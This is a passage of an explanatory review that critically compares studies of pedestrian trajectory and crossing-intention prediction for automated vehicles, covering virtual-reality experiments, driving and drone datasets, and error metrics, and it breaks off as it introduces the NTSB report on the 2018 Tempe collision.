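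The results for fixed periods of time are more convincing, because context reduced the error in both validation and testing. With one second of movement as input, the test error fell by 2.0 cm for forecasts of the next second and by 4.8 cm for forecasts of the next two seconds. But the plain LSTM still lacked the additional layers as well as the context, so some of the improvement could come from the larger network.

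### Which scenes had larger errors

Kalatian and Farooq used a method called SHAP to estimate how each feature of the scene affected the prediction error. SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose the error is 20 cm on a clear day, 26 cm on a snowy day, 22 cm on a clear night and 30 cm on a snowy night. Snow adds 6 cm if it is added first and 8 cm if it is added after darkness, so its share of the extra 10 cm on a snowy night is the average, 7 cm. Darkness adds 2 cm if it is added first and 4 cm if it is added after snow, so its share is 3 cm.

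The network that predicted one second ahead had larger errors in every snowy scene and in most night scenes. Errors also tended to be higher with faster or heavier traffic and on two-way roads with a median. Lane width had no consistent effect. Kalatian and Farooq think poor visibility and stress made people move less predictably.

People may also have walked faster in some of these scenes, which alone would increase errors measured in metres. Among the example paths in the paper, forecasts of the rest of the crossing appeared least accurate for fast walkers. Comparing each scene's error with a constant-velocity forecast's error would help separate the two explanations.

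The attributions show where errors are larger. The researchers added or removed all six features together, so the attributions do not measure how much accuracy the network would lose without information about snow or traffic.

### The same method on real driving videos

Kalatian and Farooq also trained their networks on the 47 PIE crossings. The context was whether the road was one-way, how many lanes it had and how fast the ego vehicle was going when its camera first detected the pedestrian. With one second of movement as input, adding this context reduced the validation error from 38 to 31 pixels for forecasts of the next second and from 79 to 45 pixels for the next two seconds. With two seconds of movement, it reduced the error for the next second from 45 to 30 pixels.

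These reductions of 18 to 43% are much larger than those in the virtual-reality tests, but they are probably overstated. The researchers cut the 47 crossings into as many as 2,051 overlapping samples, about 44 per crossing, to get enough data. All samples from a crossing share the same three context inputs, and the initial speed alone may be almost unique to that crossing. If samples from one crossing were in both the training and validation data, the network could have used the context to identify the crossing and reproduce its path. The researchers do not state how they divided the samples or report errors on a separate test set.

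### Automated shuttles from three directions

Li and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison in 2026. Their baseline uses the same kind of LSTM as the full model and already receives the pedestrian's positions and speed and the distance to the shuttles, so any improvement should come from the added information.

The experiment took place in a virtual version of a shopping street in Delft, without lanes, crossings or signs. In each trial, the participant walked to a marked goal while a shuttle approached at 15 km/h from 17.3 m away. The researchers varied four things:

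- the angle between the shuttle's direction of travel and the pedestrian's (45°, 90° or 135°)
- whether one shuttle came, or two with a gap of 3 or 5 s
- whether the shuttle yielded
- whether it had a display, which showed a green pedestrian symbol if it was going to stop and a red one if it was not

The shuttle comes partly from behind the pedestrian at 45° and partly from in front at 135°. Each of the 51 participants faced 12 of the 36 combinations. After removing trials with technical faults, Li and colleagues had 537 trials left.

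Participants were much more likely to cross ahead of the first shuttle when it yielded (261 of 266 trials) than when it did not (82 of 271). Of those who let the first shuttle pass, only 2 of 57 crossed in front of a second shuttle 3 s behind it, compared with 32 of 58 when the gap was 5 s. The display made little difference, perhaps because the shuttle's braking was easy to see.

The models used 2 s of movement to predict the next 2 s. The table gives the FDE for the single most likely path.

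| Information given to the model | 45° | 90° | 135° | All angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.23 cm | 21.30 cm | 23.89 cm | 23.90 cm |
| Baseline and context | 25.36 cm | 19.93 cm | 23.27 cm | 22.66 cm |
| Baseline and head direction | 26.39 cm | 20.79 cm | 23.08 cm | 23.19 cm |
| Baseline and eye direction | 25.77 cm | 20.72 cm | 22.98 cm | 22.95 cm |
| Baseline, context and eye direction | 24.67 cm | 19.31 cm | 22.25 cm | 21.88 cm |

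The baseline's error was 28% larger at 45° than at 90°. People also hesitated more and strayed farther from a straight path when the shuttle did not approach at a right angle. The largest deviations occurred at 135°, where the error was smaller than at 45°, so straying does not necessarily make a path hard to predict.

Adding all four facts about the situation reduced the overall error by 1.24 cm, or 5.2%, but did little to even out the errors across the three angles. The errors at 45° and 90° differed by 5.9 cm without these facts and by 5.4 cm with them.

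It is unclear which of the four facts helped most. Li and colleagues used SHAP to measure how strongly each fact shifted the predicted position, and found that the angle had the largest effect and the display the smallest. But a large shift can make a forecast better or worse, and they did not remove the facts one at a time to see how the error changed. They also report errors only by angle, not by yielding, gap or display.

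The angle may have been especially useful because it also indicated where the participant was heading. A pedestrian who stops or steps aside gives few clues to their destination, but participants in this experiment would usually continue towards the marked goal. A shuttle on a real shopping street could measure a pedestrian's walking angle, but their destination would be unknown.

### Gains in centimetres and in seconds

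A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.24 cm, the improvement from adding context, in about 9 milliseconds, and 22.66 cm, the remaining error, in about 0.16 s. If context improved every forecast by the same 1.24 cm, a shuttle would have no reason to brake differently.

The average improvement could also come from a few large corrections. If a model predicts that someone will stand still and they instead walk at 1.4 m/s, the forecast is off by 2.8 m after 2 s. If context prevented one error of that size in every 225 forecasts and changed nothing else, the average error would fall by the same 1.24 cm. That would be much more valuable, because the rare errors could include failing to predict that someone will step in front of the shuttle.

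Li and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with individual paths. In some, context and eye direction together helped the model anticipate hesitation or keep the predicted path the right distance from the shuttle. In others they made the forecast worse, typically when the pedestrian changed course suddenly. Reporting how often the error exceeded, say, half a metre would show more clearly what a vehicle gains from these inputs.

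Li and colleagues also scored the best of 20 paths drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Adding context lowered the FDE of the best path from 11.17 to 10.34 cm (7%), and adding both context and eye direction lowered it to 9.94 cm (11%). These percentage gains are larger than those for a single path, which suggests that the extra information also improved the spread of the forecasts.

### Why context helps longer forecasts more

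The effect of context depended on how far ahead the model predicted. The table gives eye direction relative to the direction of walking.

| Time ahead | Baseline | With context | With context and eye direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.27 cm | 0.30 cm | 0.31 cm |
| 1.0 s | 3.51 cm | 3.56 cm | 3.40 cm |
| 1.5 s | 12.47 cm | 12.22 cm | 11.66 cm |
| 2.0 s | 23.90 cm | 22.66 cm | 21.88 cm |

Adding context slightly increased the prediction error at 0.5 and 1.0 s but reduced it by 2% at 1.5 s and by 5% at 2.0 s. Li and colleagues explain that recent movement predicts the next second so well that four additional inputs mostly add noise. Later positions depend more on what the person decides to do.

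Even perfect knowledge of whether a pedestrian will cross could remove only a small error from a half-second forecast, because the decision has little effect on the pedestrian's position at first. If a pedestrian at the kerb either stays there or accelerates at 1 m/s² to a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the two possible positions are 12 cm apart after half a second and 1.8 m apart after 2 s.

The very small short-term errors may also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. They smoothed the paths with a Gaussian filter, which normally averages each position with those shortly before and after it. The last positions given to the model could therefore contain some information about the next few tenths of a second that a vehicle on the street would not have. This would make movement history look more useful, and context less useful, for short-term predictions.

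Kalatian and Farooq also found that context helped more in two-second forecasts than in one-second forecasts, at least in the tests that used one second of movement. Their forecasts of the rest of the crossing do not follow this pattern, because context helped most when only the last 30% remained, which is usually the shortest forecast. However, the validation errors contradict those results.

A two-second prediction is long enough for a slow shuttle, which can stop from 15 km/h in about 1.4 s by braking at 3 m/s². A car at 50 km/h needs 4.6 s at the same rate. Context could matter more over this longer period because pedestrians have more time to start or stop, but the Delft experiment did not test this.

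Jayaraman and colleagues developed a model that predicts pedestrian trajectories more than 5 s ahead. The situation affects its predictions mainly through the pedestrian's decision to cross. The model assumes that a pedestrian is always in one of four states: approaching the crosswalk, waiting, crossing or walking away. It also assumes a constant velocity in each state. A model that used constant velocity alone would predict that a waiting pedestrian stays at the kerb indefinitely.

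To avoid this, the model projects the cars forward at their current speeds to find when each new gap will open in front of the pedestrian. It then estimates the probability that the person will accept the gap, using inputs that include the cars' speed and distance. If the probability is above 0.5, the model draws a starting delay and a walking speed from distributions learned from the participants, and moves the person across the road. It can therefore predict that someone standing still now will be in the road several seconds later.

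Wrongly predicting the decision can cause a large error in predicted position over such a long period. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will set off at once at 1.4 m/s, but the pedestrian keeps waiting, its forecast is 7 m off after 5 s. The 0.5 threshold also turns a probability of 0.51 into a definite crossing and one of 0.49 into a definite wait, although the two cases are almost equally uncertain.

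### The vehicle's own plan to yield

Researchers often assume a model must infer whether a vehicle will yield, because an outside observer can see this only once the vehicle slows down. An automated vehicle's planning software determines whether it will yield, so the software can pass this information to the predictor before the vehicle brakes. The vehicle can also supply what its display is showing, but it would have to detect a second shuttle close behind or receive a message from that shuttle.

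The Delft experiment probably understates how useful this advance knowledge is. A yielding shuttle began to brake about 1.3 s after it started moving, when it was 12 m from the pedestrian. The model needed 2 s of movement before it could make its first forecast. By then, the shuttle's distance from the pedestrian, which the baseline already included, would usually have shown that the shuttle was slowing down. The yielding input was therefore partly redundant, even though yielding strongly affected when people crossed.

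A better test would compare forecasts made with and without the shuttle's plan as an input, while the shuttle was still travelling at full speed. Pedestrians cannot respond to a plan they cannot see, so the input should not change predictions for the first moments. It should improve predictions of later positions, once the shuttle has started to brake and the pedestrian has had time to react.

A vehicle could also run such a model twice, once assuming it will yield and once assuming it won't, and compare the predicted paths before deciding whether to yield. Virtual-reality data are well suited to training this kind of model. In Delft, the experimental design determined whether the shuttle would yield, whatever the pedestrian did, whereas drivers on a real street often brake because someone has already started to cross. A model trained on street recordings could treat these crossings as responses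 to the braking and overestimate how many people will cross if the vehicle yields.

### Eye and head direction

Both experiments also tested whether a pedestrian's attention helps predict their path. Kalatian and Farooq made their forecasts from one second of movement. Without context in the model, adding head direction to past positions lowered the validation error from 0.228 to 0.194 m for one-second forecasts and from 0.434 to 0.310 m for two-second forecasts. With context already in the model, adding head direction lowered the one-second error only from 0.162 to 0.155 m and raised the two-second error from 0.214 to 0.228 m.

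This could mean that head direction and context provide some of the same information. Someone crossing a two-way road, for example, has to look both ways, so their head movements could reveal the road type. But each figure comes from the best of many network settings, and differences of a centimetre or so may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also measured eye direction, using a tracker inside the headset. Adding eye direction to the baseline lowered its FDE by 0.95 cm, compared with 0.71 cm for head direction. The difference of 0.24 cm has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.48 cm, so it is weak evidence that eye direction is more informative than head direction overall.

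Most of the difference came from the 45° approach, where eye direction did 0.6 cm better than head direction, compared with about 0.1 cm better at 90° and 135°. People have to turn to look at a shuttle that comes partly from behind, and their eyes usually start to move 20 to 40 milliseconds before their head. They can watch one that comes partly from in front without turning much.

A shuttle approaching from behind has a poor view of a pedestrian's eyes, at least until the person turns round. A camera on a street lamp or another vehicle might have a better view. Li and colleagues expect eye direction to be more useful outside virtual reality, because a headset's narrow field of view makes people move their eyes less. However, their tracker was accurate to about a degree, which would be difficult to match with a camera several metres away.

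Adding the continuous direction of a pedestrian's gaze improved the forecast, but adding labels for whether they were looking at a shuttle made it about 1% worse. A person can glance at a shuttle before either waiting or crossing, so the label does little to predict which they will do. The continuous direction shows how far and how fast the gaze is moving, which may indicate that the person is about to turn.

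The best combination, context with eye direction relative to walking, had an FDE of 21.88 cm, 8.5% lower than the baseline's. This reduction is slightly more than the sum of the separate ones, 5.2% for context and 2.6% for eye direction. Li and colleagues also find the combined gain close to the sum, and conclude that the two provide largely different information, but they use a figure of 4.0% for eye direction. That figure comes from encoding eye direction as a point on a circle, and combining that version with context reduced the error by only 6.6%. Eye direction and context do seem to complement each other, but how well depends on the encoding.

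### Why the test needs new people

Li and colleagues put all of each participant's data in the training, validation or test set, in a ratio of 6:1:3. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the trajectories of about 15 people who were not in the data used to develop it, as a model in a vehicle would have to do with the pedestrians it meets.

Splitting the samples at random would have made the test much easier. The researchers took a new sample every 0.2 s, and each covers 4 s of past and future movement, so neighbouring samples share 95% of their positions. If one were in the training data and the other in the test data, a network could score well by memorising the training sample.

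Splitting by trial would prevent this, but a network could still learn the habits of particular participants, as may have happened with the pairs in the linked Leeds simulators. Kalatian and Farooq had an average of 18 crossings per participant and do not state whether the same people appeared in both the training and test data. Their test errors may therefore be lower than they would be for new people. This would affect the networks with and without context alike, unless one of them is better at learning individual habits.

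The Delft gains are less certain than they appear from the p-values, because the test included only about 15 people. Li and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the effect of context, but their statistical tests treat each trial as if it came from a different person. If context improved predictions for only a few participants, every trial from those few would count as separate evidence. Resampling whole participants would give a more realistic range for the gains.

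### Adding near-collisions to the training data

Virtual reality can also supply encounters that are too dangerous to stage on a road. In *JaywalkerVR*, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) built a system in which people wearing headsets walk through traffic in the CARLA driving simulator. Eighty participants jaywalked across a two-lane road, walked in the road around parked cars, crossed at a four-way stop and passed the entrance to a parking lot. This produced 572 scenes, each 10 to 30 s long.

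The researchers began with AgentFormer, which predicts the paths of everyone in a scene together. They trained it on nuScenes, a large set of recordings from vehicles in Boston and Singapore, and then trained it further on the virtual scenes. The table compares the two versions on ordinary nuScenes recordings, on nuScenes encounters between vehicles and pedestrians that resemble the virtual ones, and on the virtual scenes. The ADE is for the best of ten predicted paths. The collision rate is how often the predicted paths collide with each other.

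| Test scenes | ADE, original | ADE, with virtual data | Collision rate, original | Collision rate, with virtual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuScenes | 1.23 m | 1.44 m | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Interactive nuScenes | 1.27 m | 1.13 m | 0.317 | 0.302 |
| Virtual scenes | 1.14 m | 0.93 m | 0.327 | 0.286 |

The extra training reduced the ADE by 10.7% in the interactive recordings but increased it by 17% in the ordinary ones. In metres, the increase was larger than the reduction, so the average error would fall only if more than about 60% of encounters were interactive. Mukoya and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the interactive scenes matter more for safety, and the predicted collision rate fell in all three tests. But a predictor that is less accurate in routine traffic may also make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

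A vehicle might avoid this compromise by using the original network in ordinary scenes and the retrained one in interactive scenes. It would need to detect an interactive scene before the encounter ended, and the researchers did not test whether it could. Training on both datasets at once, rather than one after the other, might also preserve more of the original accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from similarities between the simulator and the test conditions, as Weng (2026) cautions in *A Layered Foundation for Reliable Trajectory Forecasting*, so it does not prove that realistic human behaviour made the difference. Training the network on the same virtual scenes with scripted pedestrians would show how much the human participants contributed. Extra training on real interactive scenes would also be a useful comparison, because the virtual data might help simply by making such encounters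 more common in training.

There is some evidence that the virtual paths look human. Weng asked 302 people to compare animated paths and pick the one that looked more real. They chose a virtual-reality path over one filmed on a street in about 36% of comparisons, and a scripted path over a filmed one in only 11%. The survey used eight virtual and seven filmed paths, and the real street had less traffic, which gave pedestrians there easier gaps.

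### Vehicle speed and bystanders

A search found no virtual-reality experiments that vary the vehicle's speed or a bystander's behaviour and report path errors for each condition. In the Delft experiment, every shuttle approached at 15 km/h and no other pedestrians took part. Kalatian and Farooq varied the speed limit but reported how much each variable contributed to the predictions, not the error at each limit.

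Jayaraman and colleagues came closest to an experiment on vehicle motion by varying how automated cars responded to pedestrians. All the cars approached at 35 mph. Defensive cars reacted to a person within 50 m and slowed to 4 m/s if someone was waiting at the kerb. Normal cars reacted within 30 m and slowed to 7 m/s. Aggressive cars reacted only within 10 m, did not slow for waiting pedestrians, and braked only for someone in their own lane.

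These driving styles differed in several ways, including speed, distance and the chance that a car would stop. An aggressive car at full speed could not stop for a person 10 m ahead, because it needed about 15 m under maximum braking. Comparing pedestrians' paths between the styles would therefore not isolate the effect of speed.

The closest evidence on bystanders is about crossing decisions, not paths. In Saarbrücken, accepted gaps were easier to predict when most participants followed a cautious leader. Their paths might be easier to predict for the same reason, but people walking together also have to avoid each other, which could make their positions harder to predict even if it is clear when they will cross.

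To study speed, researchers could use the Leeds design, in which cars approach at several speeds with the same time gaps. They could train a path predictor on some participants and test it on others. They would need to report its error at each speed alongside that of a constant-velocity forecast, then repeat the test without vehicle speed as an input. To study bystanders, they could have the same participants cross beside a simulated person who stands still, waits for the vehicle or steps out early. They could then test whether the bystander's movement improves the predictions by giving one version of the model only the bystander's position and another the bystander's speed and direction as well.

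## Prediction errors on recorded traffic, compared across situations

Researchers can sort recordings of real traffic by speed, road layout or what the pedestrian did, then compare a model's errors between the groups. The groups usually differ in several ways, so a larger error in one group may have little to do with the feature used to sort them.

### An error measure that allows for distance

Many of the recordings come from a camera inside a moving car. Models trained on them predict where the bounding box, the rectangle that frames the pedestrian, will be in later images, so their errors are measured in pixels. Ten pixels correspond to 8.5 cm for a person 1.7 m tall whose box is 200 pixels high, and to 34 cm when the same person is farther away and the box is 50 pixels high.

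Rasouli (2023), in *A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model*, corrected for this in an early comparison of path errors by situation. The data were the six hours of driving video in PIE, the Toronto dataset that Kalatian and Farooq also used. Each model received 0.5 s of a pedestrian's movement and predicted the next 1.5 s. Rasouli then calculated

scaled error = mean squared error of the box coordinates ÷ average area of the boxes

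When another object or the edge of the image hides part of a pedestrian, the box around the pedestrian is too small. Rasouli enlarged such boxes to the usual proportions, with a width about 0.34 times the height.

The scaled error has no unit, but its square root is roughly the typical error in metres for each coordinate, because a box with those proportions around a person 1.7 m tall covers almost exactly one square metre. A scaled error of 0.04, for example, means a typical error of about 20 cm.

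Scaling the errors can reverse a comparison. PedFormer, the best of the existing models Rasouli tested, had an unscaled error of 76 squared pixels for boxes less than 50 pixels high and 1,363 for boxes more than 300 pixels high. The scaled errors were 0.125 and 0.024, so the model was less accurate for the distant pedestrians, who have the smaller boxes.

| Situation | PedFormer's scaled error | Approximate error per coordinate |
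|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stopped | 0.016 | 13 cm |
| Ego vehicle at 5–10 km/h | 0.044 | 21 cm |
| Ego vehicle at 20–30 km/h | 0.080 | 28 cm |
| Ego vehicle above 30 km/h | 0.111 | 33 cm |
| Ego vehicle going straight | 0.023 | 15 cm |
| Ego vehicle turning | 0.147 | 38 cm |
| Pedestrian stops walking | 0.030 | 17 cm |
| Pedestrian starts walking | 0.067 | 26 cm |

### Camera motion and human unpredictability

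PedFormer's error was about seven times as large when the ego vehicle was moving faster than 30 km/h as when it had stopped. The camera moves with the vehicle, which shifts everything in the image, so the larger error is not evidence that people near fast cars are less predictable.

A model that fails to predict a car's braking can make a large error about a pedestrian who hasn't moved. Suppose someone stands still 20 m ahead of a car and 3 m to one side. If the car continues at 10 m/s, after 1.5 s it will be 5 m away and the person's bounding box in the car's camera image will be four times as high. If the driver brakes and the car covers only 12 m in that time, it will be 8 m away and the box will be only 2.5 times as high.

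This effect is large in Rasouli's results for people who stood still throughout. PedFormer's scaled error for them was 0.002 when the car had stopped and 0.116 when it was going faster than 30 km/h. For people who walked throughout, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.091. Above 30 km/h, the error was therefore larger for standing pedestrians than for walking ones.

Distance is another possible explanation. PedFormer's unscaled error was 225 squared pixels both when the car had stopped and above 30 km/h. The scaled errors differ only because pedestrians appeared much smaller on average in the recordings at higher speeds. But the scaled error rose with speed even among pedestrians of similar size in the image. For bounding boxes 100 to 150 pixels high, it was 0.017 when the car had stopped and 0.115 above 30 km/h.

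When the car turns, the whole image moves sideways. If a model misjudges the camera's future direction by one degree, its forecast for a pedestrian 20 m away is off by 35 cm. The error for turns is less certain than the error for driving straight, because only about 1,500 of the 36,000 test samples came from turns and neighbouring samples overlap.

The difference between starting and stopping probably has more to do with the pedestrians themselves. Rasouli explains that people usually slow down before they stop, which helps the model predict the stop, but someone standing still may give no sign in their movement that they are about to walk.

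### Information about the car's own motion

Two of the older models in Rasouli's comparison help show how much a model gains from knowing the car's speed. One uses only the past positions of the box. The other extends it with the car's speed and an estimate of whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The percentages below come from the unscaled errors, which the paper reports more precisely than the scaled ones.

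| Situation | Scaled error, box positions only | Scaled error, with speed and intention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stopped | 0.020 | 0.019 | 9% |
| Ego vehicle above 30 km/h | 0.320 | 0.156 | 51% |
| Ego vehicle turning | 0.430 | 0.366 | 15% |
| Pedestrian stops walking | 0.064 | 0.045 | 30% |
| Pedestrian starts walking | 0.108 | 0.081 | 25% |

The extra inputs halved the error above 30 km/h but did little when the car had stopped. They also helped much less in turns, presumably because speed does not reveal how sharply the car is turning. PedFormer, which also receives the car's rate of turn, had an error of 0.147 in turns, but its design is different too, so the extra input may not explain all of the improvement.

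Rasouli then built ENCORE, a model that also receives the car's future motion, on the assumption that an automated vehicle has already planned it. Its error was 36% lower than PedFormer's above 30 km/h and 26% lower in turns, but only 10% lower for people who started walking. This supports the view that the camera's motion causes much of the error at high speed, while errors for people who start walking are largely due to their own changes in movement.

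The gain from knowing the car's future motion may be overstated. A human drove the car in PIE, so the future motion given to the model includes any braking in response to the pedestrian. If the driver braked because someone stepped out, the model indirectly received information about the step before it happened. An automated vehicle's plan at the time of the forecast would not contain that information.

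The vehicle's motion may also help predict whether someone will cross. In *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025), the model's accuracy on PIE fell by 13 percentage points without inputs on the vehicle's motion and the pedestrian's behaviour. The paper removed both inputs together, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from each.

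Averages over all forecasts also don't show how often a model changes its prediction about the same person. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, tested whether models could tell if a pedestrian in PIE wanted to cross, as judged by people who had watched the videos. PedFormer's average accuracy per pedestrian was 72%. It fell to 55% when the researchers counted a pedestrian as correct only if every prediction for that person was right. A vehicle that acted on each new prediction could repeatedly brake and release the brakes for the same person.

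### Time to collision and crossing zones as inputs

Drone recordings avoid most problems with camera motion because software can convert the images into ground positions in metres. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) used the inD drone recordings of German intersections. They chose one without signals in Aachen, where the drone recorded 2,099 pedestrians in about four hours.

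They tested two kinds of context. One was the time to collision (TTC) between the pedestrian and each of up to nine vehicles, calculated from the outlines and current motion of both. The other was whether the pedestrian was on the zebra crossing, in one of three places where people often crossed informally, or elsewhere.

The researchers also changed the loss, the number that a neural network is trained to reduce. The original loss was the average squared error, and the new version gave 20% more weight to any error above 1 m along either axis. The table gives the results for 59,095 forecasts of the next 2.4 s.

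| Inputs | Training loss | ADE | FDE | Forecasts with ADE above 1 m | Forecasts with FDE above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Standard | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions, TTC and crossing zones | Standard | 0.205 m | 0.545 m | 213 | 7,271 |
| Positions | Weighted | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| Positions, TTC and crossing zones | Weighted | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

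The new loss alone cut the ADE from 0.210 to 0.190 m. Adding TTC and crossing zones then reduced it by only 3%, to 0.184 m, but cut the number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 m by 33.5%.

Those large errors matter more than the average because a vehicle plans around where it expects people to be. An error of 10 cm rarely changes whether it should brake, while an error of more than a metre can put a pedestrian on the pavement who is actually in the lane. (The 1 m limit is the researchers' own choice, not an established boundary between safe and unsafe errors.)

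With the weighted loss and no context, only 0.27% of forecasts had an ADE above 1 m. Errors above 1 m at the end of the forecast (FDE) were much more common, and context helped less with them, reducing their share from 10.2% to 9.6% of forecasts.

The 33.5% reduction is also less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. The researchers made a new forecast every 0.2 s, so one person who turns unexpectedly can produce several large errors in a row. The difference between 161 and 107 could come from a few pedestrians. The researchers set aside a fifth of the pedestrians for testing, at most about 420 people.

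The model with context also had a different structure from the model without it, so the extra inputs may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers tuned the weighted loss on the model with context, which may have given it a further advantage. They always added TTC and crossing zones together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They also did not report errors by TTC or by zone, so the study does not show which situations at the intersection were hardest to predict.

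How the model receives the context can affect its error more than the context itself. Feeding the same information directly into a standard LSTM raised its ADE from 0.210 to 1.562 m, almost as high as the 1.82 m that would result from assuming that someone walking at 1.4 m/s has stopped. The better model first compressed the history of TTCs into two numbers and the history of zones into another two, then combined these with the positions.

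The coding of the TTCs may have contributed to the failure. If fewer than nine vehicles were present, the researchers filled the empty places with zeros, but a TTC of zero normally means that a collision is happening now. A network has to learn that most of these zeros mean that no vehicle is there, and it may not do so reliably.

All these results come from one intersection, and the researchers drew the crossing zones by hand. A model that learns how people use one corner in Aachen may not work at another. A natural next step would be to test it on the other three inD intersections.

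### Unstructured traffic in India

Drivers in PIE mostly met pedestrians where there were signals and marked crossings. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* presents recordings from a dense urban area where many roads have neither and drivers often do not yield, even at crosswalks. The researchers selected about 5,000 pedestrians from more than 100 hours of driving.

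Existing models did worse on IDD-PeD than on PIE or JAAD, an older set of driving videos. Of eight networks, PCPA predicted crossings in IDD-PeD best, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. SGNet predicted paths best, with a best-of-20 error of 310 squared pixels over 1.5 s, compared with 88 on PIE and 197 on JAAD.

The car's speed, as well as pedestrians' behaviour, could explain why errors are larger in IDD-PeD than in PIE. The median speed of the car in IDD-PeD was about 30 km/h, while the car in PIE was stationary in many of the images. Rasouli's results suggest that this difference in speed alone would make the errors in IDD-PeD larger.

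The researchers also compared situations within IDD-PeD. An interaction here means the pedestrian and the ego vehicle influenced each other's movements. The network MTN predicts a single path, so its errors are much larger than SGNet's best-of-20 errors.

| Situation | SGNet's path error (squared pixels) | MTN's path error (squared pixels) | PCPA's AUC for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal or crosswalk | 281 | 1,215 | 0.66 |
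| Neither | 329 | 1,765 | 0.72 |
| Day | 330 | 1,633 | 0.74 |
| Night | 301 | 1,704 | 0.65 |
| No interaction | 227 | 1,328 | 0.73 |
| Interaction | 581 | 2,668 | 0.69 |

Path errors differed most between cases with and without an interaction. SGNet's error was 2.6 times as large when the pedestrian interacted with a car, but the researchers did not adjust for the pedestrian's distance. People who interact with a car are probably closer to it, and a mistake of the same size on the ground produces 2.6 times the squared pixel error at 10 m as at 16 m. The scaled error from PIE would help show how much of the difference remains after accounting for distance.

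The researchers' definition of an interaction also contributes. They labelled each encounter after seeing how it ended and counted anyone who suddenly changed direction to avoid the car as interacting, so the group contains many people whose paths changed unexpectedly. A vehicle cannot use this label to identify unreliable forecasts in advance, because the label depends on what the pedestrian does next.

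Paths were easier to predict where there was a signal or crosswalk, which the researchers attribute to smoother movement and fewer interactions. But the PCPA model was worse at predicting who would cross at these places, perhaps because the decision depended on the colour of the light rather than on anything visible about the pedestrian.

### Night-time recordings and dense streets

In IDD-PeD, darkness made crossings harder to predict but hardly affected path prediction, and SGNet's path error was slightly lower at night. SGNet uses only bounding boxes, which people had drawn by hand. A vehicle would have to detect the pedestrians itself, and the test leaves out this step, which darkness probably affects most.

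The older datasets are of little use for measuring night-time performance. PIE has no night footage and JAAD has only three night clips out of 347, according to *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026). Takken and You collected dashcam videos from Amsterdam, Tokyo, Hong Kong, New York, Madrid and Buenos Aires, then asked people and two general-purpose AI systems to predict who would cross.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 score |
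|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 80.2% |
| ChatGPT | 79.1% | 63.6% |
| Gemini | 60.0% | 42.5% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted crossings that happened, with recall, the share of real crossings that the model predicted. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model scores well only if both are high.

If the F1 scores refer to crossings and everyone judged the same clips, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that between 24% and 36% of people crossed. Always predicting that nobody would cross would then have been right at least 64% of the time, more often than Gemini was. Takken and You did not run the same test on daytime videos, so their results do not measure how much harder prediction is at night. They also did not test models built specifically to predict crossings.

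Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, used fixed surveillance cameras, which avoid camera motion. They selected periods at four sites when pedestrians and vehicles mixed closely. On this footage, Trajectron++, the path predictor from the driver benchmark, had a pedestrian ADE of 0.96 m over 4.8 s, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 m on five older recordings of people walking, mostly away from traffic.

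Vehicles may have made these pedestrians harder to predict, but Peng and colleagues also left out stationary people, who usually have the smallest prediction errors. The dataset includes only 457 pedestrians, which may be too few to train the network well. Comparing people near vehicles with people far from them at the same sites would be more informative.

### Nearby pedestrians as inputs

Other pedestrians' behavior can change a person's decision to cross, so information about them might improve predictions. Cangut and Alver (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, compared networks with and without this information. They combined three sets of driving videos, JAAD, PIE and PSI, for a total of 4,835 pedestrians. The networks used about half a second of movement to predict whether the person would enter the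 road in the next 0.5 to 1 s.

A bidirectional LSTM network used only the pedestrian's own movement, while Social-LSTM also used its own summaries of how everyone within 5 m had been moving. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Own movement only | With nearby pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 84.06% | 84.57% |
| Precision | 79.82% | 85.02% |
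| Recall | 88.78% | 84.13% |
| Missed crossings per 100 crossings | 11 | 16 |
| False alarms per 100 crossings | 22 | 15 |

Cangut and Alver conclude that modelling interactions between pedestrians gives a significant advantage, but it raised the F1 score by only half a percentage point. The network that included nearby pedestrians gave about eight fewer false alarms per 100 crossings but missed about five more people who crossed. Missing a crossing is usually more dangerous than braking unnecessarily, so the network with the higher F1 score could be the worse choice for a vehicle.

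The two networks may be equally good at separating people who cross from people who wait. Each network gives every person a probability of crossing, and raising the threshold for predicting a crossing produces fewer false alarms but more missed crossings. Cangut and Alver report results at one threshold for each network. Comparing false alarms at the same recall would show whether the neighbours added useful information.

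Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to information about neighbours, because the two networks also process a pedestrian's own movement differently. Comparing Social-LSTM with and without that information would be a fairer test. Reporting results separately for pedestrians with nobody within 5 m would also help, since the extra input cannot improve predictions for them.

### The Tempe collision

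In March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the system's data to reconstruct what it predicted in the last seconds before the crash.

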